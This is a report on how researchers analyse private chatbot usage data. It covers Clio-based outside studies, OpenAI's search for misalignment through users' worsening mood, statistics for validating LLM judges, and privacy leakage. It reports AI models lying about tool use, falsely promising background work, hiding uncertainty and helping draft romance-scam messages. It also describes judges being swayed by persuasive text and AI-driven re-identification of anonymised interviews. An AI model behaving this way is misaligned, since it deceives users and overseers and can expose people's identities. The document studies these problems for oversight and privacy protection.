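Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff chose which questions to study using Claude's usage data. In spring 2026, the company let three outside groups design their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but did not see the conversations themselves. The Stanford and Oxford groups studied conversations on Claude.ai, and METR studied conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders run and publish independent studies of its usage data (Anthropic, 2026).

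The groups chose the research questions and wrote the facets. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company's staff helped them put their questions into a form the software could run, and its legal and privacy teams approved the final versions. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy, so it could not block a finding for being embarrassing.

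Anthropic's staff then read every cluster description before handing it over. They removed or edited 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.33% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. These clusters contained 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The staff kept most descriptions of misuse but cut those that explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards. They also withheld one of Oxford's facets because they suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London also attacked the output before its release.

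This arrangement gave the groups substantial but incomplete independence. Anthropic had picked groups it already knew, paid for the runs, and asked for some corrections to how they described its methods. The groups also had to accept its brief explanations of what it had removed. But Anthropic published the exact outputs the groups received, so anyone who doubts a conclusion can at least redo the analysis from the same clusters.

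#### Trial runs on readable conversations

Each group tested its facets on WildChat before using them on private data. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first. The team then rewrote the prompts until the labels matched on every conversation in the sample.

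Perfect agreement on ten conversations is weak evidence. A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The researchers had also used disagreements on these same conversations to fix the prompts, so a separate set that nobody had used for tuning would have been a fairer test.

The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the labels varied or were mostly the same. It measured this with normalised entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K, where pⱼ is the share of conversations with label *j* and K is the number of labels. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. It was 0.75 for the facet that rates how critical a task is. In another set of facets, the check revealed that the model kept choosing 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the team switched to a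 scale of 1 to 6, which has no middle value. But the check can't show that the labels are correct, since a judge that picked them at random would score close to 1.

WildChat is also an imperfect stand-in for Claude's logs because it contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Its researchers normally deal with this by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

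Even so, readable data can reveal a mistake that no one would find in the totals. For a 2025 study of people who turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic labelled WildChat conversations by hand and revised its definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. The first sample contained many requests to create content, so the researchers excluded those. A request for a story about a lonely widow is little evidence that the person asking is lonely, and a count of "conversations about loneliness" would not have shown that it included such stories.

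#### What the three groups found

The Stanford team found that people use Claude for higher-stakes work than earlier research had suggested. Of the conversations involving a task with something at stake, 56% were "consequential" or higher, meaning the work affected outsiders, was hard to undo, or could do serious financial or operational damage. The share was highest for legal and financial guidance.

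Two details make that finding less striking. Anthropic's announcement reports it as over half of Claude conversations, but that excludes the 34% that had no such task, and the figure for all conversations is about 37%. The definition of a "consequential" task is also broad, since one example in the prompt is a client email that needs careful wording. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check any of the labels against Claude's own data. They expect "a small number" of errors, but a trial on ten conversations per facet gives little confidence about how small that number is.

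The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and more inclined to push back where Claude refused or disagreed. Claude's manner may have changed users' moods, but cheerful users may equally have made Claude warmer. The way these were measured could also exaggerate the link, because a model inferred both the user's feelings and Claude's behaviour from the same transcript, and one friendly phrase could raise both ratings.

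METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures time savings by dividing the estimated time for a task without AI by the estimated time with it. If Claude judges that a task would have taken three hours and the user spent 30 minutes, the result is 6. Preliminary results from the pilot suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

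METR compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This suggests that Claude can rank tasks by length, but the correlation would be the same if every guess were double the true time. A constant error would not affect the comparison between models, but people may give newer models different work, on which Claude's guesses could be further off. In its earlier analysis, METR read a sample of 100 messages to check that a person had typed them rather than another copy of the agent. It could not do this with the pilot data.

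### Anthropic's advice on reading clusters

After the trials, Anthropic wrote guidance for the outside groups that describes the tool's weaknesses. The first is that a model will answer a question even when the conversation contains no answer. In Anthropic's example, the facet is users' attitudes to running. A user asks for book recommendations, and Claude concludes that the person dislikes running because they prefer sitting still.

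This becomes serious when the question is about faults. If the clinic vendor asked "What did the summary get wrong?", it would receive a fault for every letter, and the clusters would make every summary look faulty. Anthropic advises offering an answer such as "nothing notable", or first asking a separate yes-or-no question to filter out conversations where nothing happened. The Stanford team used such a filter when it studied friction between people and Claude, and asked its further questions only about conversations that contained friction. That still left 49.7% of the conversations, but the definition of friction covered anything that slowed the user down, including a request for clarification.

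Descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm, partly by design. Anthropic built Clio with safety investigations in mind, and wrote in one of its prompts that clusters which "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to describe a conversation, and the cluster's name may then emphasise the worst examples. An analyst may see ordinary legal guidance described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging described as "overconfidence". This bias is useful to a safety team that will investigate each case, but the clinic vendor can't read the conversations and might withdraw a product over an exaggerated fault.

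The size of a cluster is a poor guide to how common something is. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, because Claude words its answers differently each time and k-means draws boundaries where there are no natural gaps. One run might put half of the missing blood tests under "restore omitted tests" and half under "correct incomplete summaries", and next month's run might split them differently even if the assistant hasn't changed. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a fixed set of labels, with open-ended clusters to show what each label contains. The vendor would therefore use the cluster as a hint, add "does the summary omit a test that the letter asks for?" to its rubric, and count how often the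 answer is yes.

Finally, the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic never tested facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and it warns researchers not to cite the figures in support of clusters based on them. This affects the Oxford study most, because it measures emotions and Claude's behaviour. The vendor can also cite Clio's tests only as evidence that the software can recognise a request to restore a blood test, not that it can judge whether the assistant was at fault for leaving the test out.

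### Searching for users whose mood worsens

OpenAI tried a narrower search, aimed at its models' mistakes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that users often react when a model lets them down, even if they don't complain or haven't understood what went wrong. An AI judge looks through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. When it finds them, it considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change and, if so, explains what. Software then clusters the explanations to find common themes. As in deployment simulation, the judge saw only conversations from people who share their data with OpenAI.

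A user's reaction can reveal problems that are hard to see in the reply alone. In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The code worked as written, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply might have passed it. After running the code, the user complained that all their data was gone.

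Other faults show up only over many messages. ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to take the obvious next step, until the user told it to stop. One such question is harmless, so a rubric for grading single replies would give no reason to flag it.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore a useful but weak clue. If 1% of other conversations contain a violation, about 2% of these do. In the remaining 98%, the user became unhappy for some other reason, perhaps because ChatGPT correctly told them something they didn't want to hear. Searching by mood also misses many violations. If the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those would contain only about a tenth of all violations (0.05 × 2 out of 0.05 × 2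 + 0.95).

A user's mood is a particularly unreliable sign of a problem when the harm falls on someone else. ChatGPT helped one user write increasingly intense messages asking another person for money, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the messages mentioned the writer's distress, which it attributed to the user. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

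The method also reveals more about individuals than Clio does. The judges quote the conversation to support their diagnoses, and OpenAI published accounts of single cases after rewording them and removing the quotations. The clinic vendor couldn't accept such output. It could have a judge look for doctors who become irritated, but it would have to apply something like Clio's minimum group sizes and privacy check to the explanations before anyone saw them.

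### How OpenAI checked the diagnoses

In some conversations, later messages support the judge's verdict. For example, the spreadsheet user described the lost data. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised for hours to finish work in the background, then eventually admitted that it could not do it.

To test the method as a whole, Sheahan first compared the clusters with what people already knew about OpenAI's models. The judges found that GPT-5 had more problems with its tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These findings matched the release notes and the complaints on social media, although nobody had told the judges which faults to expect. This shows that the method can detect real differences between models. The comparison is less helpful for checking a fault that nobody has noticed before, because there are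 no public complaints about it.

The second check used real conversations and people's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which human experts had labelled by how serious each problem was. Judges scored each case from 0 (no problem) to 7. GPT-5's scores were closer to the experts' than those of the older o3, and o3's were closer than those of o1, the oldest of the three. The newer models also had higher F1 scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's flags that are correct and R is the share of real problems that it finds. Most of the improvement in F1 came from finding more of the problems.

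OpenAI had made problems more common in the test set than in real traffic. This was sensible, because otherwise the experts would have spent most of their time labelling conversations in which nothing went wrong. But it also makes the judge's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in practice, because real traffic has a higher proportion of harmless conversations that a judge could flag by mistake. Sheahan doesn't report what share of the flags would be correct in real traffic.

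## How can anyone tell whether the grades are right?

Sheahan could compare OpenAI's judges with experts because there were conversations the experts were allowed to read. This is the normal way to check a judge. People grade a sample of the items it graded, without seeing its grades, and count the disagreements. The clinic vendor has a judge and many letters, but nobody on its staff may read them.

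For a yes-or-no question, two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real wrong doses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct summaries that it leaves unflagged. Both numbers depend on the text as well as the model. A judge that reads cleanly typed letters almost perfectly may do much worse on scanned ones, where a speck of dust can turn "10 mg" into "1.0 mg". If the vendor measures the error rates on other text, it must assume they also hold for the private letters. How safe that assumption is depends on where the other text came from.

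| Source of the labels | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversations | Testing the wording of a rubric on ordinary cases | Whatever people do only in private, or only in this product |
| Invented cases with known answers | Measuring how many errors the judge overlooks | Messy real text, and errors nobody thought to invent |
| Users who consent | Real, recent conversations | People who decline, and subjects they hold back |
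| The customer's own staff | The very text that the judge grades | Customers who refuse, and errors that busy staff overlook |
| A second judge | A cheap comparison on the private text | Mistakes that both judges make |

### Checking a judge on public conversations

Chatterji and colleagues did not read the ChatGPT messages they studied, so they checked their classifier prompts on WildChat. *WildChat* (2024) explains that the collection's creators gathered about a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect the transcripts. People labelled a sample of these conversations, and Chatterji's team compared those labels with the model's. David Deming, a member of the team, writes in the newsletter forklightning that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science", partly because the context behind a request is often missing.

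The sample contained only 149 conversations, according to a review of the study on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, and the people who labelled them often disagreed with each other. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human labellers agreed moderately on the topic of a conversation (kappa 0.46), but their agreement on the quality of the interaction was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.13). If people can't agree on what a good interaction is, there is no right answer to compare the judge with, and a more capable model wouldn't help. The sample of 149 conversations is also too small to test rare labels, since a topic that makes up 4% of conversations would appear in about six of them.

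Later studies of readable conversations suggest that judges are fairly good at recognising what a conversation is about. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a model sorted messages into twelve kinds of health request, such as questions about symptoms or help with medical paperwork. It agreed with human labels on 82% of 100 messages, compared with 17% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.17) / 0.83, or 0.78. This may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers tested only messages whose label matched the whole conversation's, which probably excluded some of the confusing ones.

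*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for a classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use. The researchers tested it on 194 conversations after dropping ambiguous ones, and accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. A second classifier sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing. It found most of the conversations that people had labelled "Expressing", but it also gave that label to requests for information or work in which the user had disclosed something personal. A count based on it would therefore overstate how often people use ChatGPT to express themselves.

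Kappa doesn't reveal this kind of lean, because it counts disagreements regardless of their direction. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* found a kappa of 0.743 between its classifier and its human reviewers' consensus, and took this as a sign that the remaining disagreements came from real ambiguity rather than systematic error. Agreement was nearly the same on conversations the researchers had not used to develop the prompt, which is reassuring. But to rule out systematic error, they would also need to show that the mistakes in each category roughly cancel out.

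Judges seem much less reliable at deciding whether the chatbot did its job. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the two authors labeled 300 WildChat conversations by whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, completed part of it, or failed. They agreed on 62% of the labels (κ = 0.25). The model judge agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%.

The researchers had drawn equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three labels, because failures are rare. When they reweighted the sample to match the whole collection, the expected agreement rose to 72% and 81%, and the reader who had agreed less with the model now agreed more than the other reader, although no labels had changed. Raw agreement depends heavily on how many easy cases the sample contains, so it means little unless the researchers also report how they chose the sample. In the clinic example, if one in a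 thousand summaries had a wrong dose, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect reader on 99.9% of them.

Apart from simple errors, the model was mostly responding to whether the user's request was concrete enough to complete at all, which a greeting like "Hi" is not. The researchers could see this only by reading the conversations, because the totals would have looked like a completion rate.

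### Does a check on WildChat carry over?

WildChat's users differ from the public. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the collection, notes that the service mainly attracted developers and others connected to IT, and that its anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration. A different paper also called *How people use ChatGPT* compared WildChat with a broader sample and found that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven.

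WildChat can still be a useful place to test a judge, despite having too many programming questions, if the judge recognises those questions equally well everywhere. The test is less reliable when conversations of the same kind look different in WildChat and in the production logs. For example, a shopkeeper's half-sentence about a spreadsheet that "keeps doing the thing" is harder to label as technical help than a developer's request for a Python script.

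The judge's settings also have to suit the new data. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals runs the prompts from the 2025 study on gpt-5-mini and cuts each message off after 5,000 characters. That is enough for most chat messages, but a two-page hospital letter may be longer, and the list of drugs is often at the end. A vendor that copied this setting could have a judge that performed well on WildChat but never received half of the doses in the letters.

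*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* took its prompts from the earlier research and did not repeat the human check, because the original researchers had already done one. This is reasonable for broad categories applied to the same public collection, but the earlier check would be weak evidence that a prompt works with a new model, language or kind of document.

#### OpenAI's comparison with private traffic

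OpenAI can test WildChat against private logs because its software is allowed to grade both. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll published a study of whether a group with no access to private logs could estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

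Estimates from WildChat match the real rates only roughly. Ninety-five percent of them were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000. The rates of different misbehaviours span four orders of magnitude, so the estimates can still separate the common ones from the rare ones. The correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65.

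Outsiders may care more about which of two models behaves better. Williams and colleagues found that comparisons using WildChat identified the better-behaved model 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but someone relying on these comparisons would still choose the wrong model more than a third of the time.

The old conversations exposed a new fault. GPT-5.1 tended to pass off browser calculations as searches, which no model did when people wrote the WildChat messages in 2023 and 2024. When GPT-5.1 replied to those messages, it did this about as often as in real use. This makes sense because the fault comes from the model, and a request for arithmetic is enough to trigger it.

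Sheahan and Carroll report that errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour than for the other categories. These six, which include lying about tools and promising to work in the background, mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the gap, because the average error over all the honesty-related categories was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat probably did worse on the six because most of the sampled conversations were short. About 67% had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

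Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's judge reads when it looks for dishonesty. When the judge didn't have it, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Williams and colleagues warn that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. The comparison also has the same weakness as deployment simulation. One judge graded both sets of replies, so a close match can't show that the judge's grades are right.

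The clinic vendor could use a modest version of this idea by running its judge on both its fictional letters and the private ones, then comparing the share of summaries flagged in each set. A large gap would be a sign that the two sets differ in some way that affects the judge's grades, but a small gap would be only weak evidence that they are alike.

### Planted errors and labels from the clinics

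Invented cases are useful because whoever writes them knows the right answer. The Thoughtful Technologist tested the published prompt on work-related messages with an invented conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual remark. The model labelled it as not related to work. One example can't show how often this happens, but the test took only a few minutes and exposed a weakness that anyone could look for on a larger scale.

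The vendor could also plant errors in real summaries without anyone reading them. A program picks a summary at random, changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a temporary copy, and passes the copy to the judge along with the original letter. The judge should now report a wrong dose, whatever else the letter contains. Repeating this a thousand times gives an estimate of the judge's sensitivity on the private text itself. But the program plants only the errors it was programmed to plant. Models make subtler errors, such as attaching a dose to the drug on the line above, and the judge may well catch fewer of those.

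Planted errors don't measure specificity. To measure it, someone has to read summaries that the judge flagged and decide whether each flag was justified. Users sometimes agree to let people read their conversations. *How people use ChatGPT*, the paper that compared WildChat with a broader sample, mentions recent studies in which people donated their ChatGPT histories. These donations give researchers real, recent text, but someone who has asked a chatbot about an affair or a criminal charge is probably less likely to volunteer.

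A better option is for the vendor to ask the clinics' doctors to check the summaries, because they may read their own patients' letters. The vendor's software could choose flagged and unflagged summaries at random, show them to a doctor in mixed order, and return only four counts: how many in each group the doctor found right and wrong. The software should hide the judge's answers, since a doctor who knows that a summary was flagged will look harder for a mistake. The results would still depend on which clinics agree to take part, since a well-organised practice with time for labelling may also receive unusually tidy letters.

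### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once the vendor has estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the flagged rate with a little algebra. The judge flags summaries with real errors, but it also flags some correct ones by mistake.

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

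Suppose 0.1% of summaries contain a wrong dose, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 summaries, 100 are wrong, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 correct ones, which is 999. The judge therefore flags 1.09% of all summaries, about eleven times the true error rate, and about 92% of its flags are false.

The formula recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example used the right specificity: (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001. Suppose the vendor still believes that the specificity is 99%, when on these letters it is really 99.5%. The judge flags 0.59% of summaries, and the correction gives (0.0059 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about −0.46%. An error rate can't be negative, so the vendor would notice that something was wrong. If it instead assumed 99.5% when the truth was 99%, the correction would give 0.66%, which is believable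 but more than six times the true rate.

Half a percentage point of specificity is hard to measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that most evaluations give only a single figure, and it proposes confidence intervals that account for two sources of chance: which items the judge happened to grade, and which items people happened to label when they measured the judge's errors. Write *r* for the true rate, *f* for the observed rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. If the judge graded *n* summaries, and people labelled *m*₀ correct and *m*₁ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

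SE² ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 100,000 graded summaries, the first term alone would give a margin of about ±0.07 percentage points. But if the vendor measured specificity on 500 correct summaries, the second term widens the margin to about ±1 point, ten times the rate the vendor is trying to measure. Grading another million summaries would barely narrow it. To do that, the vendor would need tens of thousands of labelled summaries, which is close to the amount of reading it wanted to avoid.

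The raw flag rate still puts an upper limit on the true error rate. The real errors that the judge caught can't outnumber its flags, so the true rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by the judge's sensitivity, here 1.09% / 0.9, or 1.2%. If the vendor has a sound estimate of sensitivity from planted errors, a low flag rate means that the error rate is low too, even when nobody can check the flags. A high flag rate is much harder to interpret, because it could come from real errors or from false alarms.

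### Why changes are easier to trust than levels

The formula also shows why a constant error does little harm to a comparison. Subtracting one month's observed rate from another's gives

change in observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true rate

The false flags cancel out, so as long as the judge is better than chance, the observed rate moves in the same direction as the true rate. In the clinic example, it moves 89% as much. The vendor can tell whether things got worse without knowing the specificity.

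Grading errors distort percentage changes more. If the true rate of wrong doses doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the observed rate goes from 1.09% to 1.18%. On a chart, the doubling of a dangerous fault would look like an 8% rise, which a manager could easily dismiss as noise.

A new version of the judge makes the comparison unreliable, even when the new version is better. Suppose its specificity improves from 99% to 99.1% in the month when the true rate doubles. The observed rate then drops slightly, from 1.09% to 1.08%, even though the product has got worse. The vendor should therefore keep the exact model version and the wording of the rubric fixed, and run the old and new judges on the same letters before it switches. This is easy to forget when another company hosts the judge and retires old versions on its own schedule.

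A judge's error rates can also change while the judge stays the same. If a large hospital starts sending scanned letters in March, specificity may drop that month. Error rates can also differ between two versions of the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying the same correction to another without a reason to think the rates are equal. It recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, a shared correction is hard to defend. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

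### Getting more out of a few human labels

When people can label a small random sample of the same text, there is a way to avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians published it in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. The judge grades everything, people grade the small sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

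estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose the vendor wants to know what share of letters ask the family doctor to arrange a test. The judge answers yes for 34% of 100,000 letters. Doctors at the clinics label 500 random letters and find that the judge wrongly answered yes for 30 of them and wrongly answered no for 20. The judge therefore overcounted by 10 letters out of 500, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 32%.

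The standard error is about 1.4 points. With the doctors' 500 labels alone it would be about 2.1, and they would have to label nearly 1,100 letters to do as well without the judge. The judge helps because it is usually right, so the differences between its answers and the doctors' vary less than the answers themselves. The method's main advantage is that it is valid even with a bad judge, which only widens the margin of error.

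When errors are rare, the method can widen the margin of error so much that using the judge makes the estimate less precise. In the wrong-dose example, nearly all the disagreements between doctor and judge are false flags, which are ten times as common as real errors. With 1,000 labelled summaries, the plain method has a standard error of 0.32 points, compared with 0.10 if the vendor ignores the judge. Later versions of the method give an unhelpful judge less weight, which prevents this loss of precision but leaves little benefit from using the judge.

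It is more efficient for the doctors to read flagged summaries. Suppose they read 200 of the 1,089 and find 17 with a real error. That suggests about 93 real errors among all the flagged summaries, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 140. To estimate how many errors the judge missed, they could read 1,000 unflagged summaries, but they would probably find no errors, and that result would still be compatible with almost 300 missed errors among the 98,911. The vendor can instead plant errors and measure how many the judge catches. If it catches 90% of them, the estimated total is about 93 / 0.9, or 103 wrong doses in 100,000 summaries, very close to the true figure of 100. The vendor doesn't need to know the judge's specificity for this estimate, but it does have to assume that real errors are about as easy to catch as planted ones.

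These checks all require labels from the private text. The guarantee of prediction-powered inference holds only if the labelled items are a random sample of the items that the judge graded. If the labels come from the public WildChat dataset or from three clinics that volunteered, the formula still produces an estimate and a margin of error, but the margin doesn't cover the most likely source of error, which is that the labelled items may not resemble the ones the judge graded.

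### When the judge has a bias

When no one can label the private text, companies often compare the grades with a second model's. The two models can agree on most replies and still produce very different rates for a category, so the figure a company reports depends on which model it uses. *The Company You Keep*, a 2026 study of how chatbots respond to users with manipulative, narcissistic or callous traits, had GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet sort the same 767 replies into four categories. The models agreed on 88.7% of them, but GPT-4o labelled 39 replies (5%) "ambivalent" and Claude labelled 116 (15%), because GPT-4o usually went with the stronger signal.

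Two judges can also make the same mistake. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect medical tests without knowing who is ill, by assuming that the tests fail independently. That assumption probably doesn't hold for language models trained on much the same text. If the assistant reads "µg" (micrograms) as "mg" (milligrams), a thousandfold error, a judge built on the same model is likely to misread it too and pass the summary.

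A judge might also prefer replies from its own maker's models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models with an OpenAI judge and then swapped in a second one, but this could not rule out such a preference. OpenAI's models follow similar policies, so any OpenAI judge might treat those policies as correct.

Comparing the grades with a rival's test is more informative. Anthropic's Petri tool puts models through invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Both methods scored eleven of the models, and they ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. If OpenAI's judge had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, the rankings would probably have differed more. A mild preference is still possible, especially between models that are nearly tied. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure ordinary quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and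 admits uncertainty. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour.

The text in the log can also sway a judge. Telling the judge to ignore requests in the transcript, as OpenAI does for Signals, should help against outright commands, but it does less against text that is merely persuasive. A hospital letter may include the line "Doses checked by pharmacy", and a summary may end with "All doses match the original letter". Neither line is an instruction, but either could make a judge less likely to flag an error. The vendor can measure this effect using fictional letters, by adding such a line to summaries with planted errors and counting how many flags disappear.

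This matters most if the vendor uses the judge's grades to improve the assistant. Suppose it tries twenty versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest flags. That version may have fewer flags because it gets more doses right or because it adds a reassuring last line, and nobody at the vendor can open a letter to find out which. Before adopting the new version, the vendor should have doctors at the clinics label some of its summaries, or at least test it with a judge from another company that played no part in the selection.

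## Can private details leak through the results?

The four counts that a clinic's doctors send back reveal almost nothing about any patient. But the vendor also wants error rates for each drug and clinic, and descriptions of doctors' complaints, and it may want to publish both. These can leak private details through missed names, combinations of facts that identify someone, or copied phrases. A reader may also work out a hidden count by subtraction, and an attacker may plant conversations designed to reveal someone else's secret. A company that only counts missed names can badly misjudge its risk.

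### Names that the software misses

De-identification software does very well on tidy test text. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that its model caught 99.7% of the identifying characters in a synthetic English benchmark, while a general-purpose tool called GLiNER caught 97.8%. GLiNER's score fell to 96.3% on a second benchmark and 90.3% on a third, so a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

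Small miss rates also add up, because a letter contains many identifiers. If a hospital letter has ten identifiers and the software has a 2% chance of missing each one, about 18% of letters will contain at least one missed identifier (1 − 0.98¹⁰). This assumes the misses are independent, but software that misses a patient's surname in the first line may well miss it in the rest of the letter too.

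Language models recognise some people's names much less reliably than others. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would make sense either way and asked 12 language models to find the personal data. GPT-5 found 97% of common American first names but only 72% of the ambiguous names, and 12% of those that resemble minerals.

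The texts were deliberately confusing. When the researchers showed human volunteers some of the names that models often missed, they recognised only 66% of them as people. A real letter usually has more clues, such as "Mrs" or a date of birth, so software should do better there. But the errors fall on the same people each time, so a patient called Adomite may get less protection than one called Williams in every letter the hospital sends. OpenAI also lists rare and regionally uncommon names among the weaknesses of Privacy Filter, its model for masking personal details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*.

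Privacy Filter masks eight kinds of detail: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI lets developers adjust how aggressively the filter masks them. None of the eight covers a diagnosis or an occupation, so a letter about a lighthouse keeper with a rare blood disorder could still identify that person after the name and address were masked.

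### Facts that identify someone together

People disagree about which of these other facts to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) labels details in 200 documents as either always sensitive or sensitive depending on the context. When 85 people redacted some of the documents, they agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the always-sensitive details, but on only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones.

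The benchmark's scoring reflects this disagreement. Software gains points for masking the always-sensitive details and loses points for masking harmless text, but in most documents it loses no points for leaving the context-dependent details alone. It could therefore get a perfect score and still leave in the lighthouse and the blood disorder. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, and the best group of general-purpose models averaged 0.71.

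A more direct test is whether someone can still work out who the text is about. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings involving invented people, whose characteristics they took from US census records. They ran anonymisation tools on the text and had GPT-4.1 guess the missing facts. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts that fewer than five Americans would be likely to share them.

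| How the text expressed the facts | Re-identified with no anonymisation | Re-identified after anonymisation (average of all tools) | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 100% | 44% | 22% |
| In unusual forms, such as slang or odd formatting | 98% | 69% | 33% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% | 19% |

When the text stated the facts plainly, the tools usually removed the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations such as a date of birth, a state and an occupation. The tools hardly helped with facts that the text only implied, probably because there was no particular word to mask. These percentages are useful for seeing where the tools fail, but they don't apply to ordinary users, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whose characteristics made them easy to single out.

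Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify scientists from 125 interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after redacting some details. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist discussed published work. Li had language models search the web for that work, and they linked six of the 24 interviews to specific publications. Each took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li checked the matches by comparing methods, timelines and the make-up of the teams. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities.

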